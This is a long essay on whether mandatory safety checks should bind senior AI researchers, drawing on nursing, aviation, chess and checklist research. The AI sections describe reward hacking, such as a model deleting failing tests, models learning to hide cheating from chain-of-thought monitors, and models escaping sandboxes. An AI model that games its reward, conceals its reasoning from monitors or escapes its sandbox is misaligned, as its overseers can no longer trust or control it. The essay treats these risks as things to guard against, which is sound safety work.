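# Should formal safety procedures bind experienced AI researchers and engineers, and when should they be relaxed?

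## What is a safety procedure in AI research, and whom does it bind?

A safety procedure is a set of written steps, checks or approvals that an organisation expects people to follow in a task that could do harm. Hospitals, airlines and chemical plants have used such procedures for decades. Laboratories that build large AI models also use them to govern how staff add data to a training run, who reviews a code change before it takes effect, and what evidence a company wants before it releases a model. In all these places, people disagree about whether the most skilled staff should follow the same procedures as everyone else.

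In a hypothetical case, a senior researcher has built a new reinforcement learning (RL) environment, which is a task, with tools and scoring, used to train a model by reward. She wants to add it tonight to a production training run, which produces a model for release. The laboratory requires a check on every new environment, but the colleague who does the checks has gone home, so the researcher would have to wait until tomorrow. She has built dozens of environments and thinks this one is fine, and she may well be right.

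The purpose of the check depends on what an environment does to a model. In the training loop described by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader scores the model's attempt. Training then uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. The grader is a program or another model, and its score typically lies between 0 and 1, according to technical documentation from NVIDIA. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program and the score depends only on whether any tests fail. A model that deletes the failing tests gets full marks, a problem researchers call reward hacking, and training then makes it more likely to delete tests.

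Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People and automated monitors read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves that out. This is the reason for a rule that graders should not see the chain of thought. If they do, the reward may come to depend on how the reasoning looks, and the model can learn to hide its intention while it continues to cheat. All of this happens inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. OpenAI builds its own from restricted privileges, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet.

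So the check on the new environment should cover at least three things: whether the model can score without doing the task, what the grader can see, and whether the sandbox is closed. Before training, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examines environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that this process found numerous problems in time to fix them, but Anthropic knows that it missed some and has not measured how effective it is. The company also disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected environments for computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic is unsure how much this changed the model's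 reasoning. OpenAI found the same fault in some of its own training, as the AI safety group Redwood Research recounts in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

### The forms a procedure takes

The lightest way for a laboratory to add its check to the researcher's evening is a checklist, a short list of steps or conditions to confirm rather than full instructions for the work. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the surgeon Atul Gawande distinguishes two kinds. With a read-do list, people carry out each item as they tick it off, as with a recipe. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and experience, then stop to check that they have missed nothing. Grossi, in notes on the book, recommends do-confirm lists where an organisation wants to give people some autonomy, and read-do lists for emergencies or where the order of steps is critical.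 Either kind needs a definite pause point, which for the researcher would be just before she commits the environment to the run. Her do-confirm list might have three lines and take ten minutes, and she could complete it without waking a colleague.

In a second-person review, someone who did not build the environment reads the code, may look at a sample of what the grader actually receives, and reports any problems. The reviewer need not have the power to refuse the work. If approval is required, the work waits until a named person with authority agrees to it, and that person then shares the responsibility. In practice, a single click often records both review and approval, which blurs the difference between having read the work and permitting it.

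A safety case is a much larger undertaking. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, a form borrowed from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires the argument to be defensible and to concern a particular system in a given context. A laboratory would be unlikely to write a safety case for a single environment, but it might write one for the whole training run and include the checks on individual environments as part of the evidence. OpenAI describes safety cases as a "north star" that it is still working towards, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

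Another kind of procedure is the hard stop, a check built into tools or infrastructure that must be passed before work can continue. For example, training software might be set up not to load an environment that has no passing result on file. The Indian Express reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend a related device, an alert system that can reach an on-call person and automatically pause a run in which the model has begun to misbehave. A hard stop applies even if the researcher forgets the check or disagrees with it. But its effect depends on who can switch it off, and at a laboratory that may well be the senior engineers.

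The form of a check does not determine how binding it is. A lab can make a checklist compulsory but treat a review as a courtesy that people skip when they are busy.

### How much a rule leaves to judgement

Rules also differ in how much they specify in advance. In 1998 the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste sorted them into three levels. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, restates these levels with examples from industry.

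A goal specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system that reaches the company's "High" capability level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before deployment, but someone still has to work out what is sufficient.

A process rule sets out the steps for reaching a decision but leaves the outcome open. OpenAI, for example, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own employees), and another before it moves to external deployment.

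An action rule names the behaviour itself, such as wearing an approved hard hat anywhere on a building site. "Graders must not see the chain of thought" is an action rule. Another is OpenAI's rule that teams alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary must pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

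Anyone can check whether an action rule is being followed without waiting to see whether an accident happens. But Hale and colleagues observe that action rules multiply, because each covers so little, and that they have more exceptions, including situations where following the rule is dangerous. Goals and process rules have fewer exceptions but give less guidance. There is also strong pressure to use action rules where people will have little time to decide, which fits the 30-minute limit.

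Perhaps their most useful observation for the researcher's case is that someone always chooses the exact action. If the laboratory has written only that environments must not reward cheating, she will decide tonight how to check for that. The person who writes a detailed check for the laboratory makes that decision earlier, probably with more time but certainly without having seen this environment.

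*Compliance with basic rules* (2016), a study of a French hospital by Kœnig, Vandangeon-Derumez and colleagues, distinguishes "basic" rules, which people can follow to the letter, from "complex" rules, which need interpretation. A stop sign is basic because even a new driver can obey it fully every time. Speed limits are complex, since drivers and police treat them as rough instructions not to go too fast and disagree about the exceptions. A basic rule also has undisputed wording, demonstrably works, and is largely independent, so changing it affects little else.

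The ban on showing graders the chain of thought seems close to basic, while a ban on environments that encourage cheating is clearly complex. But even the first ban has unclear cases. A contributor notes in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where a grader is bound to see it.

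### Slips, mistakes and departures

When a required step does not happen, the reason matters. The psychologist James Reason, whose work shaped the study of accidents in medicine and industry, counted both errors and procedural violations as unsafe acts in *Human error* (2000). Errors are unintended, and he divided them into slips, lapses and mistakes. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes his 1990 definitions, in which slips and lapses are failures to carry out or remember a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. Strictly, a slip is a failure of attention and a lapse is a failure of memory, a distinction that *What do family physicians consider an error?* also attributes to Reason. Here, "slip" covers both cases, in which someone fails to do what she meant to do. A mistake is a failure of judgement, in which someone carries out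 her plan but the plan is wrong. A violation is deliberate, and "departure" is a better word for it because it leaves open whether the decision was wise.

A slip, a mistake and a deliberate departure from procedure could each put the same faulty environment into tonight's run. In a slip, the researcher means to turn off a setting that passes the full transcript to the grader, but a message interrupts her and she forgets. In a mistake, she never looks at the setting because she wrongly believes that the shared template already removes the chain of thought. In a departure, she knows that the laboratory requires a check but starts the run without it, because it is late and she trusts her work. The training data would look the same in each case, but the remedies would differ. Better knowledge would have prevented the mistake but not the slip, which calls for a reminder, a second person's review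 or a hard stop. A reminder would not help with the departure, because she has already decided to skip the check.

Experience prevents some errors better than others. A researcher who has once found a leaking grader knows to look for the next one, so she will make fewer mistakes of that kind. Experience gives less protection against slips, which happen in familiar work. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* sorts South Korean accidents from 2010 to 2017 by the categories of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. It places slips and lapses in very familiar tasks that need little conscious attention, and describes them as errors of experienced or well-trained people. That is how the scheme defines them, so it doesn't show how often experts slip compared with novices. James Reason and Alan Hobbs held in 2003 that organisations can moderate human fallibility but never eliminate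 it, which is the first principle in Aerossurance's *James Reason’s 12 Principles of Error Management*.

*The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* covers 2,563 near misses and adverse events around surgery at a single hospital, with 4,346 reported causes. "Procedure not followed" accounted for 16.2% of the causes, "mistake or forgotten" for 15.4%, and not knowing the procedure for 5.6%. Training most directly addresses the last of these, which was much less common than the other two. The categories are coarse (a procedure "not followed" may have been forgotten or deliberately skipped), and the totals do not separate senior staff from junior.

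Drift is the gradual spread of departures until they become normal practice. For example, the researcher skips the check once, nothing bad happens, and a month later her whole team skips it. A waiver is a recorded permission to skip or change a required step, given by someone with the authority to give it. The unchecked environment might enter the run tonight through either a waiver or a departure, but with a waiver there is a record and a second person has agreed. Safety researchers disagree about whether departures are misbehaviour to suppress or skilled people's adjustments to local conditions. *Working to rule, or working safely?*, by Hale and Borys, traces this disagreement through the literature.

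### Three questions about one check

"I shouldn't have to do this" can mean several things, and arguments about procedures often go wrong because people are answering different questions.

One question is whether the check should exist at all. If it finds nothing, or only trivial problems, the laboratory should drop it for everyone, because exempting only senior staff would hide the fact that the check isn't useful. The laboratory can find out by recording what the check catches and how much time and effort it takes.

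Whether a worthwhile check should bind experts is a separate question, because it might catch many errors by newcomers and almost none by veterans. Neither evidence about the average employee nor a veteran's confidence settles this. The answer also depends on what the check is for. Provan and Rae (2019), in their chapter for safety professionals, list several purposes of rules, including setting hard boundaries, storing what an organisation has learned, and coordinating people. A check that serves coordination may bind an expert for reasons unrelated to her skill. For example, if the monitoring team assumes that no grader has seen the chain of thought, it needs to know that this is true of every environment, including hers. Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that Anthropic's error arose because many groups built environments in parallel while nobody was directly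 responsible for making sure that all of them kept the chain of thought hidden. If so, the error could have happened even if every group was highly competent.

A rule can bind everyone and still allow exceptions, so it also matters who may waive the check. Hale and colleagues think that very few "golden rules" have no exceptions. The power to grant one might belong to the researcher herself, any colleague who has not worked on the environment, an on-call safety lead, or a committee that meets weekly. The choice affects how soon a researcher working in the evening could get an exception, even though the rule and the people it binds stay the same.

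### Who counts as experienced

The discussion above assumes that the researcher is experienced, but it is unclear what that means. Nursing has a worked-out definition. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five levels of skill, from novice to expert, and Kœnig and colleagues apply them to hospital staff. Newly qualified nurses are usually "advanced beginners", the second level. With practice they become "competent", able to apply the rules reliably and without supervision. The hospital in the study used "experienced staff" to mean people at this level, which is well below that of an expert whose judgement might replace the rule.

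AI research has no such ladder in common use, and years of experience are a poor substitute. A person with fifteen years in machine learning may have little practice with language models, and even someone who has worked with them for years may be new to a particular laboratory's training software. Someone may have built a hundred environments without learning that several were faulty, because nothing visibly broke. The error that Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview report had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

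Working conditions also change quickly. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after a misconfiguration briefly gave an internal research model limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed on October 1 with additional safeguards and has barred internet access for frontier-model training. A researcher who knew the old arrangement thoroughly would have had, at most, a few days' experience with the new one when she returned.

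## Why do some students of expertise say that rules hinder experts?

The skill levels that Kœnig and colleagues applied to hospital staff are part of a theory of why people need rules less as they improve. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed it at the University of California, Berkeley, with some funding from the US Air Force. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that beginners follow abstract rules and can progress further only through experience with concrete cases. In a companion paper, they used the model to criticise a proposal for training aircrews to make emergency decisions.

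The brothers based the 1980 report on interviews with pilots, flying manuals, a psychologist's research on chess players, and an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, which they adapted to learning a foreign language. They ran no experiments, and they distrusted laboratory studies because people behave differently when they know that someone is studying them. One of their examples was research on judges who set bail and pass sentence. In the laboratory the judges followed published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on what lawyers and probation officers recommended. The brothers concluded that experience had taught the judges to trust experts over rules. It may have, but the comparison shows only that experienced judges departed from the guidelines, not whether their decisions were better or worse as a result.

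### From novice to expert

The names of the stages have changed a little since 1980. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) contains the version now in common use and illustrates each stage with the example of a driver.

A novice driver learns to change into second gear when the speedometer needle reaches 10. She can apply this rule without knowing anything about driving, because it refers only to a number on a dial. The Dreyfus brothers call such a number a context-free feature. The rule works on a flat road, but on a hill or with a heavy load the car may stall. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine and changes up when it sounds as if it is racing. Nobody can define that sound for her precisely, so she has to learn it from examples.

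A competent driver knows of more things that might matter than she can attend to. She therefore chooses a goal, such as getting round the curve of an exit ramp safely, and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. No manual lists every situation she will meet, so she has to make the choice herself, and she feels responsible when it goes badly. A proficient driver no longer has to choose what to attend to. On a wet curve she feels at once that she is going too fast, though she still has to work out whether to brake or just ease off. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without deliberating. Dreyfus's explanation is that experts have learned to tell a great many situations apart, each with its own response. By one estimate, expert chess players can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

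In the model, relying on rules also hinders learning. Stuart Dreyfus wrote that "if one seeks the safety of rules, one will not get beyond competence". Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, likewise treat letting go of rules and procedures as essential to advancing. If they are right, moderately skilled staff in a laboratory that writes an action rule for everything may never develop the judgement they will need in situations the rules don't cover. This is a reason to leave people some decisions of their own, but it has little bearing on whether someone who already has that judgement should confirm three settings before a training run.

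Some students of expertise claim that rules and reflection make experts perform worse. Dreyfus and Dreyfus support this with the experience of pilots. An expert pilot who suddenly reflects on what he is doing finds that he flies less well, and feels that he is controlling a complicated machine rather than just flying. This is an anecdote, though many people will recognise the experience from driving or playing an instrument, and it concerns attention during a fast physical task.

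### What Benner found among nurses

Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied the model to hospital nursing in a 1982 article in the *American Journal of Nursing* and a 1984 book, *From Novice to Expert*. Her first study, from 1978 to 1981, included 21 paired interviews with newly graduated nurses and the experienced nurses who supervised them. Researchers also interviewed or observed 51 other experienced nurses, 11 new graduates and 5 senior students. A later study, reported in *From beginner to expert* (Benner, Tanner and Chesla, 1992), drew on 105 nurses in the intensive care units of eight hospitals. According to Benner's *From Novice to Mastery-II* (2022), these nurses met in small groups, sorted by years in practice, and told two interviewers about their own cases. The researchers also watched some of them at work.

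Benner was writing about novices when she said in the 1982 article that following rules "legislates against successful task performance", though the line could be read as an argument for exempting experts. The full sentence, as quoted in on-linelearning.ca's *From Novice to Expert*, gives her reason, that rules can't show a novice which tasks matter most in a real situation. A new nurse with eight things to do at a bedside does not know which of them to drop when the patient suddenly gets worse. She still has to work by rules, since she has little else to go on, but Benner's point is that they won't be enough.

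Benner's claims about more skilled nurses are milder. Proficient nurses become somewhat frustrated when a teacher gives them context-free principles, and they usually answer with cases in which the principle would be wrong. Benner therefore recommends teaching them through case studies. This is advice about training, so a nurse who is bored by a lecture on drug doses may still need a colleague to check the dose. UAMS Health's hospital handout *Benners Stages of Clinical Competence* (2023) describes experts as grasping each situation intuitively and going straight to the right region of the problem, without wasting time on unlikely diagnoses. But Benner wrote in 1982 that experts need analysis in unfamiliar situations, and also when their first grasp of a situation is wrong and no other view occurs to them.

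In 2022 she took a similar position on protocols, calling them indispensable for novices, advanced beginners and competent nurses. At later stages of skill, an understanding of the particular patient begins to guide decisions, and nurses can question a protocol, which is much less than ignoring it, when both the patient's condition and the science give them reason to.

A case in Benner's 2022 article illustrates her point. An expert nurse was looking after a baby with complex heart disease, whose breathing tube had come out earlier that day. Around midnight the baby looked slightly pale and his lungs crackled a little. By two in the morning he looked worse and his lungs sounded very wet. The nurse took a blood gas, a test of how well the blood is carrying oxygen and clearing carbon dioxide, and then woke the doctor. The doctor listened and decided that the lungs were dry and the noise was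 the stethoscope rubbing on the chest. She refused to give Lasix, a drug that helps the body shed fluid. A chest X-ray then showed the lungs "completely whited out". The doctor was still unconvinced, but she telephoned a senior colleague, who ordered the drug. The nurse gave it, saw that the baby was failing, and took another blood gas without waiting for an order. Before the result came back, the nurse and her colleagues had begun pumping air into his lungs by hand. The result was terrible, and they put the breathing tube back. The baby recovered and went home.

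The nurse was right and the doctor was wrong, and a rule that made the nurse defer in everything might have killed the baby. But she also checked her intuition. She compared what she heard at two o'clock with what she had heard at midnight, measured the blood gases, and asked other nurses in the unit to listen to the lungs. The only step she took without an order, and her clearest departure from procedure, was an extra test. Benner's story therefore gives little support to the researcher who wants to skip a check so that she can start her run tonight.

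Another difficulty is that the nurses chose which stories to tell, and one who had been equally sure but mistaken would have had less reason to offer hers. Benner does not present the skill as infallible. In *Clinical Reasoning, Decisionmaking, and Action*, Benner, Hughes and Sutphen write that individual practitioners can be mistaken, and that clinicians standardise what they can, such as how to measure blood pressure. They add that clinicians need some things, such as standing orders, that they do not question while acting.

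Benner distinguishes expertise from long service. She describes a group of nurses with at least twenty years' experience whom nobody asked to supervise newcomers or advise on difficult cases. Jane Rubin, who led the analysis of their interviews, thought they had never learned the distinctions that expert nurses draw. A rule exempting anyone with twenty years' experience from a procedure would have exempted all of them.

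### The argument and its weak points

The general case against binding experts is roughly that a procedure can cover only the features of a situation that its author can name in advance. Real situations differ in more ways than anyone can list, so every procedure leaves out some of the context. Skilled judgement consists largely in noticing that context and seeing which parts matter. On this view, an expert who disagrees with a procedure is probably responding to something its author did not foresee, and an organisation that makes her follow it anyway wastes her skill. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, similarly says the skill lies in knowing when and how to adapt a procedure.

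Procedures clearly leave things out, but it doesn't follow that an expert who disagrees with one is probably right. She may have seen something its author missed, or she may be tired, in a hurry, or wrong, and these can feel much the same to her. How often such disagreement reflects real insight is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one kind of task to another.

The conclusion also depends on the procedure replacing the senior researcher's judgement, which only some procedures do. If the laboratory prescribed every step of designing an environment, it would lose much of what she can do. A do-confirm checklist leaves the design to her, so it takes a few minutes and perhaps some patience, but it doesn't restrict her use of her skill. If the check requires a colleague who has gone home, she has to wait until the next day, which is a fair complaint about how the check is staffed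 but has nothing to do with context.

The argument that rules hinder experts also does not apply to slips, such as forgetting to switch off a setting, because a slip does not result from understanding the situation better than the checklist's author did.

### Intuition that can be measured

Critics within nursing worried about where Benner's view places authority. In *Benner and expertise in nursing*, Cash (1995) criticised her method and her interpretation of nursing, and argued that she represents a retreat into tradition and authority. The worry could arise because, if experts know things they cannot put into words, a newcomer who doubts an expert has no argument to examine, and only other experts can say who the experts are.

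Benner (1996), in *A response by P. Benner to K. Cash*, denied that her work was inherently conservative. She wanted to put into words the knowledge and skill that nurses already have, so that it could raise new questions for nursing science, and she did not treat tradition as the only source of authority. She thought her opponents might hold the more conservative position, if they assumed that people can formalise everything and that skill is just mechanically following rules held in the mind.

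Benner argues convincingly that no rulebook could contain all of nursing, but Cash's worry still applies to laboratories. When a senior researcher tells the colleague on call that an environment is fine because she has built dozens, the colleague can only defer to her or refuse. If she instead describes what she looked at, he can examine the same things. Such a description would also fit Benner's own project of putting skill into words.

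In *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* (2008), the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy accept that expert intuition is real, that it is fast, that people are unaware of how it works, and that it takes in a situation as a whole. But they add a requirement from the chess psychologist Adriaan de Groot that intuitions must be right more often than not to count as intuitions. Applying this standard requires counting failures, and they point out that the method Benner and her colleagues used gives no way to estimate how often nurses' intuitions are wrong.

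Critics also doubt the stages of the Dreyfus model. In the largest of Benner's studies, the researchers assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, but other research has found that neither is always a sign of expertise. People can also be fluent in one part of a field and clumsy in another. In some fields, experts think more abstractly than beginners, contrary to what the model predicts. Physics experts, for example, solve problems using deep principles, while novices go by surface features.

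Both sides cite chess. Stuart Dreyfus describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker master, and Dreyfus concluded that Kaplan could play well with his analytical mind fully occupied. Gobet and Chassy call the experiment informal, and cite better-controlled ones in which similar distractions substantially impaired play. Shorter thinking time also made players worse, though by less than one would expect if they relied on calculation alone. So strong players recognise good moves quickly but still need to think about them.

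Gobet and Chassy offer an alternative, template theory, in which intuition is pattern recognition. With practice, people store a large number of patterns, called chunks, and link many of them to actions. Patterns that recur often can grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A chess template may hold 10 to 15 pieces. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, which helps explain how experts take in so much at a glance. Gobet and his colleagues have built parts of the theory into a computer program that closely reproduces how chess players of different strengths move their eyes and remember positions. When Gobet and Chassy wrote, it was an open question whether the theory carries over to nursing, where emotions and relationships matter more.

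The theory also assumes that experts have the same mental limits as novices. Both can attend to only one thing at a time and hold just four items in visual short-term memory. A senior researcher sees more in a page of environment code than a newcomer does because she recognises larger patterns. But when a message interrupts her, she has no more spare attention than the newcomer, and that is when a written list of settings is most useful to her.

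Gobet and Chassy give several reasons why experts' intuitions sometimes fail. Nobody can learn every relevant feature, even with years of practice, and under time pressure an expert may miss some of the features she knows. When surroundings change, a cue that used to help can become misleading. Some fields, such as stock market prediction, have no reliable patterns to learn.

An expert can also notice the right things and combine them badly. In a 1972 study, Hillel Einhorn had pathologists code features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rate how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that used the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. For a laboratory, this suggests asking the senior researcher separate questions about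 the grader, the reward and the sandbox, because a single overall judgment may leave out much of what she has noticed.

*Slowing down when you should*, a 2007 paper on expert judgment in medicine, treats switching between quick recognition and deliberate analysis as central to expertise. On this view, an expert often pauses without being told to. But she has to notice something unusual before she slows down, whereas a fixed pause point applies even when a faulty environment looks ordinary.

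### When guidance makes skilled people worse

Some experiments have found that guidance can make skilled people do worse, which adds to the anecdotal evidence that rules can harm experts. Some of the best known appear in *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), by the educational psychologists Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller. They taught trade apprentices to understand electrical circuits. Some apprentices studied diagrams with written explanations built into them, and others studied the diagrams alone. At first the apprentices learned more with the explanations, but as they gained experience that advantage faded and the plain diagrams began to work better. Sweller and his colleagues later named this the expertise reversal effect. They argue that working memory is limited, and that a person who already understands the circuit still has to read the text and match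 it against what she knows, which takes up attention without teaching her anything.

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while doing one of two tasks. The golfers either listened to a series of tones and reported a particular one, which drew their attention away from the putt, or attended to their swing and said "stop" at the moment they finished it. They putted more accurately while listening for the tone. In a second experiment, novice and experienced footballers dribbled a ball through a slalom course. Novices did better when they attended to what their feet were doing, while experienced players did better when they attended to their weaker foot but worse when they attended to their stronger one.

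The result for the weaker foot is the most useful one for deciding whom a procedure should bind. Attending to each step helped players when they used that foot but hurt the same players when they used the stronger one. Rousse and Dreyfus similarly allow that people may drop back to an earlier stage in a novel situation. An exemption based on seniority would miss such differences within one person.

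Neither experiment closely resembles a check before a training run. A putt takes a second or two, and the harmful instruction applied during the stroke. Beilock's study did not test whether golfers putt worse if they first confirm that they are holding the right club. A researcher does the check after the environment is finished and before the run starts, so there is no fluent movement to disrupt. A closer match to the experiments would be an engineer making an urgent repair to a live system while a colleague insists that she read out every step of a manual. That could well slow her down and break her concentration.

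Kalyuga's study measured what apprentices learned, whereas a senior researcher doesn't use a checklist to learn. The wasted-attention explanation may still apply to laboratory checklists. If each item comes with a paragraph of explanation, such as why graders should not see the chain of thought, a veteran has to read through what she already knows and will probably start to skim. She may then miss the one line that changed last week. The obvious remedy is to keep the list short and put the explanations on a separate page for newcomers.

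Dreyfus and Dreyfus also describe an older experiment that bears on how to word rules. Twenty-four people had to decide which items to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. When the items were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed letter must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 chose correctly. With an abstract version of the same problem, only 7 did. The brothers took this as evidence that people reason from familiar, concrete experience. If so, experts as well as beginners should catch more faults when told to "open three grader inputs and look for reasoning text" than when told to "verify grader isolation".

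These experiments therefore give a laboratory good reason to keep its checks brief and concrete, and to place them before or after the skilled work. But they do not measure how many errors checks prevent when experts use them. Trials of checklists with experienced clinicians provide much more direct evidence on that question.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They set out to find where they disagreed, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on more than they had expected. They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only when the surroundings are regular enough to offer dependable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear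 feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when they have had no chance to learn the cues.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was admired for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, and each new case made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

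The two conditions are useful because one can apply them to a task without first deciding who is an expert. Some tasks in AI research meet them and others plainly don't, and the same person often does both kinds in a day.

Intuition works well for debugging a crash, because the same fault tends to leave the same traces and the engineer often learns within minutes whether a fix has got the program running. Someone who has done this for years can glance at an error message and go straight to the likely cause, much like Benner's expert nurse, and a rule that made her work through a fixed list of possibilities would waste her time. But a fix can stop the crash without curing the fault, so her intuition about where to look deserves more trust than her belief that the problem is gone. For example, she might tell the program to skip any data that causes an error, after which it runs smoothly but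 trains on the wrong data.

Intuition is more reliable for some judgments about a model's tone than for others. A researcher who has read thousands of answers can often tell that a new version flatters people more than the last one did, even if she cannot say which sentence showed it. Colleagues who read the same answers give her quick feedback, but they may share her blind spots, and feedback on how the model affects people who talk to it for weeks is much slower and less clear. Her feeling that something is wrong is still a useful warning that takes little effort to get. OpenAI learned this in 2025, when it released a flattering update to GPT-4o that some testers had felt was slightly off. Her feeling that all is well is weaker evidence, because many of the problems that would contradict it have not had time to appear.

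Experts get little feedback on whether a sandbox they set up is closed, although the task would seem to suit them because computer networks follow fixed rules. A sandbox with a gap runs jobs just as well as a closed one, so nobody notices the gap until a model or an attacker finds it. A researcher who has set up fifty sandboxes has learned to do it quickly, but unless someone tested them, she has not learned whether they were closed. Her trouble-free record may mean that she is careful, or only that no model has yet tried to get out.

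Here a check can provide feedback that the work itself does not. A short script that tries to reach an outside address from within the sandbox shows in seconds whether that address is reachable. It cannot rule out every route, since a connection through some permitted internal service might still lead outside. But she learns something from each failure, and over time the script could improve her intuition about sandboxes, contrary to the argument that procedures stunt expertise.

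Foreseeing how a model will exploit a reward is the hardest of these tasks to do by intuition. Some tricks recur, such as deleting the tests that a program fails, and an experienced researcher will look for them. But a more capable model may find tricks that no earlier model could carry out, so the cues she learned from past environments become less reliable. This is the changing environment that Gobet and Chassy describe. The feedback also comes late, and it can mislead her as it misled the typhoid doctor. If the grader misses the exploit, the model's score goes up, which looks like success. Each such run would make her surer of her judgement without good reason.

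A laboratory can improve on this by letting the current model attempt the task before training begins and having someone read the highest-scoring attempts. It could also test its experts by having senior researchers write down, before each run, which environments they expect the model to exploit and how. A colleague would later compare their predictions with what happened, including in environments they had passed as safe. Junior staff could make predictions about the same environments. If the senior researchers did much better, the laboratory would have a reason to rely on them for this task that did not depend on their confidence or years of service.

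## Do mandatory checks reduce errors by experienced clinicians?

Hospitals provide the best evidence on the effects of requiring skilled people to complete checks, because their staff repeat the same procedures thousands of times and hospitals record the infections and deaths that follow. Some of the most striking results come from inserting central lines, a routine task in intensive care. A central line, or central venous catheter, is a thin tube that ends in or near the heart and lets staff give drugs and fluids. Bacteria that enter with the tube can infect the patient's blood.

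### Central lines in Michigan

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report that these infections cause up to 28,000 deaths a year in intensive care units (ICUs) in the United States. They followed 103 ICUs, mostly in Michigan, that were trying to get clinicians to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed. American public health guidelines already recommended all five. The units gave staff some teaching, a cart with all the supplies, and a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, a colleague stopped the procedure, except in an emergency.

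Researchers measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one patient with a line for one day counts as one catheter-day. The average rate was 7.7 before the programme and 1.4 about a year and a half after it began. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units had no infections in that quarter.

The study had no randomised comparison group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, which could have distorted the result. But the estimated fall was larger among the 53 units with continuous records, at about 85% compared with 66% overall.

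The units also adopted a daily goals sheet and a broader programme to improve safety culture, which makes it harder to tell what caused the fall in infections. Chlorhexidine also became easier to find. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their line kits, and six weeks after the researchers wrote to chief executives, 64% stocked it in their carts. Nobody had the resources to watch the insertions, so Pronovost and colleagues could not say how often clinicians followed the five steps, and they did not record who put the lines in. The whole package probably worked, but the study can't show how much the checklist contributed or whether it helped senior doctors.

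### The nurse's authority to stop

Two of the same researchers, Peter Pronovost and Sean Berenholtz, had earlier worked on a similar programme in one surgical ICU at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz et al., 2004) describes what happened there in more detail, including how often doctors missed a step.

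For two weeks in late 2001, nurses watched doctors insert or exchange central lines and filled in a checklist without telling them. The doctors followed every guideline in only 62% of the 26 procedures, none of which was an emergency. They always sterilised the site and wore sterile gloves, but they cleaned their hands in only 16 cases. They probably knew the guidelines, because for about a year the hospital had required anyone who inserted central lines to complete an online course on infection control and pass a ten-question test.

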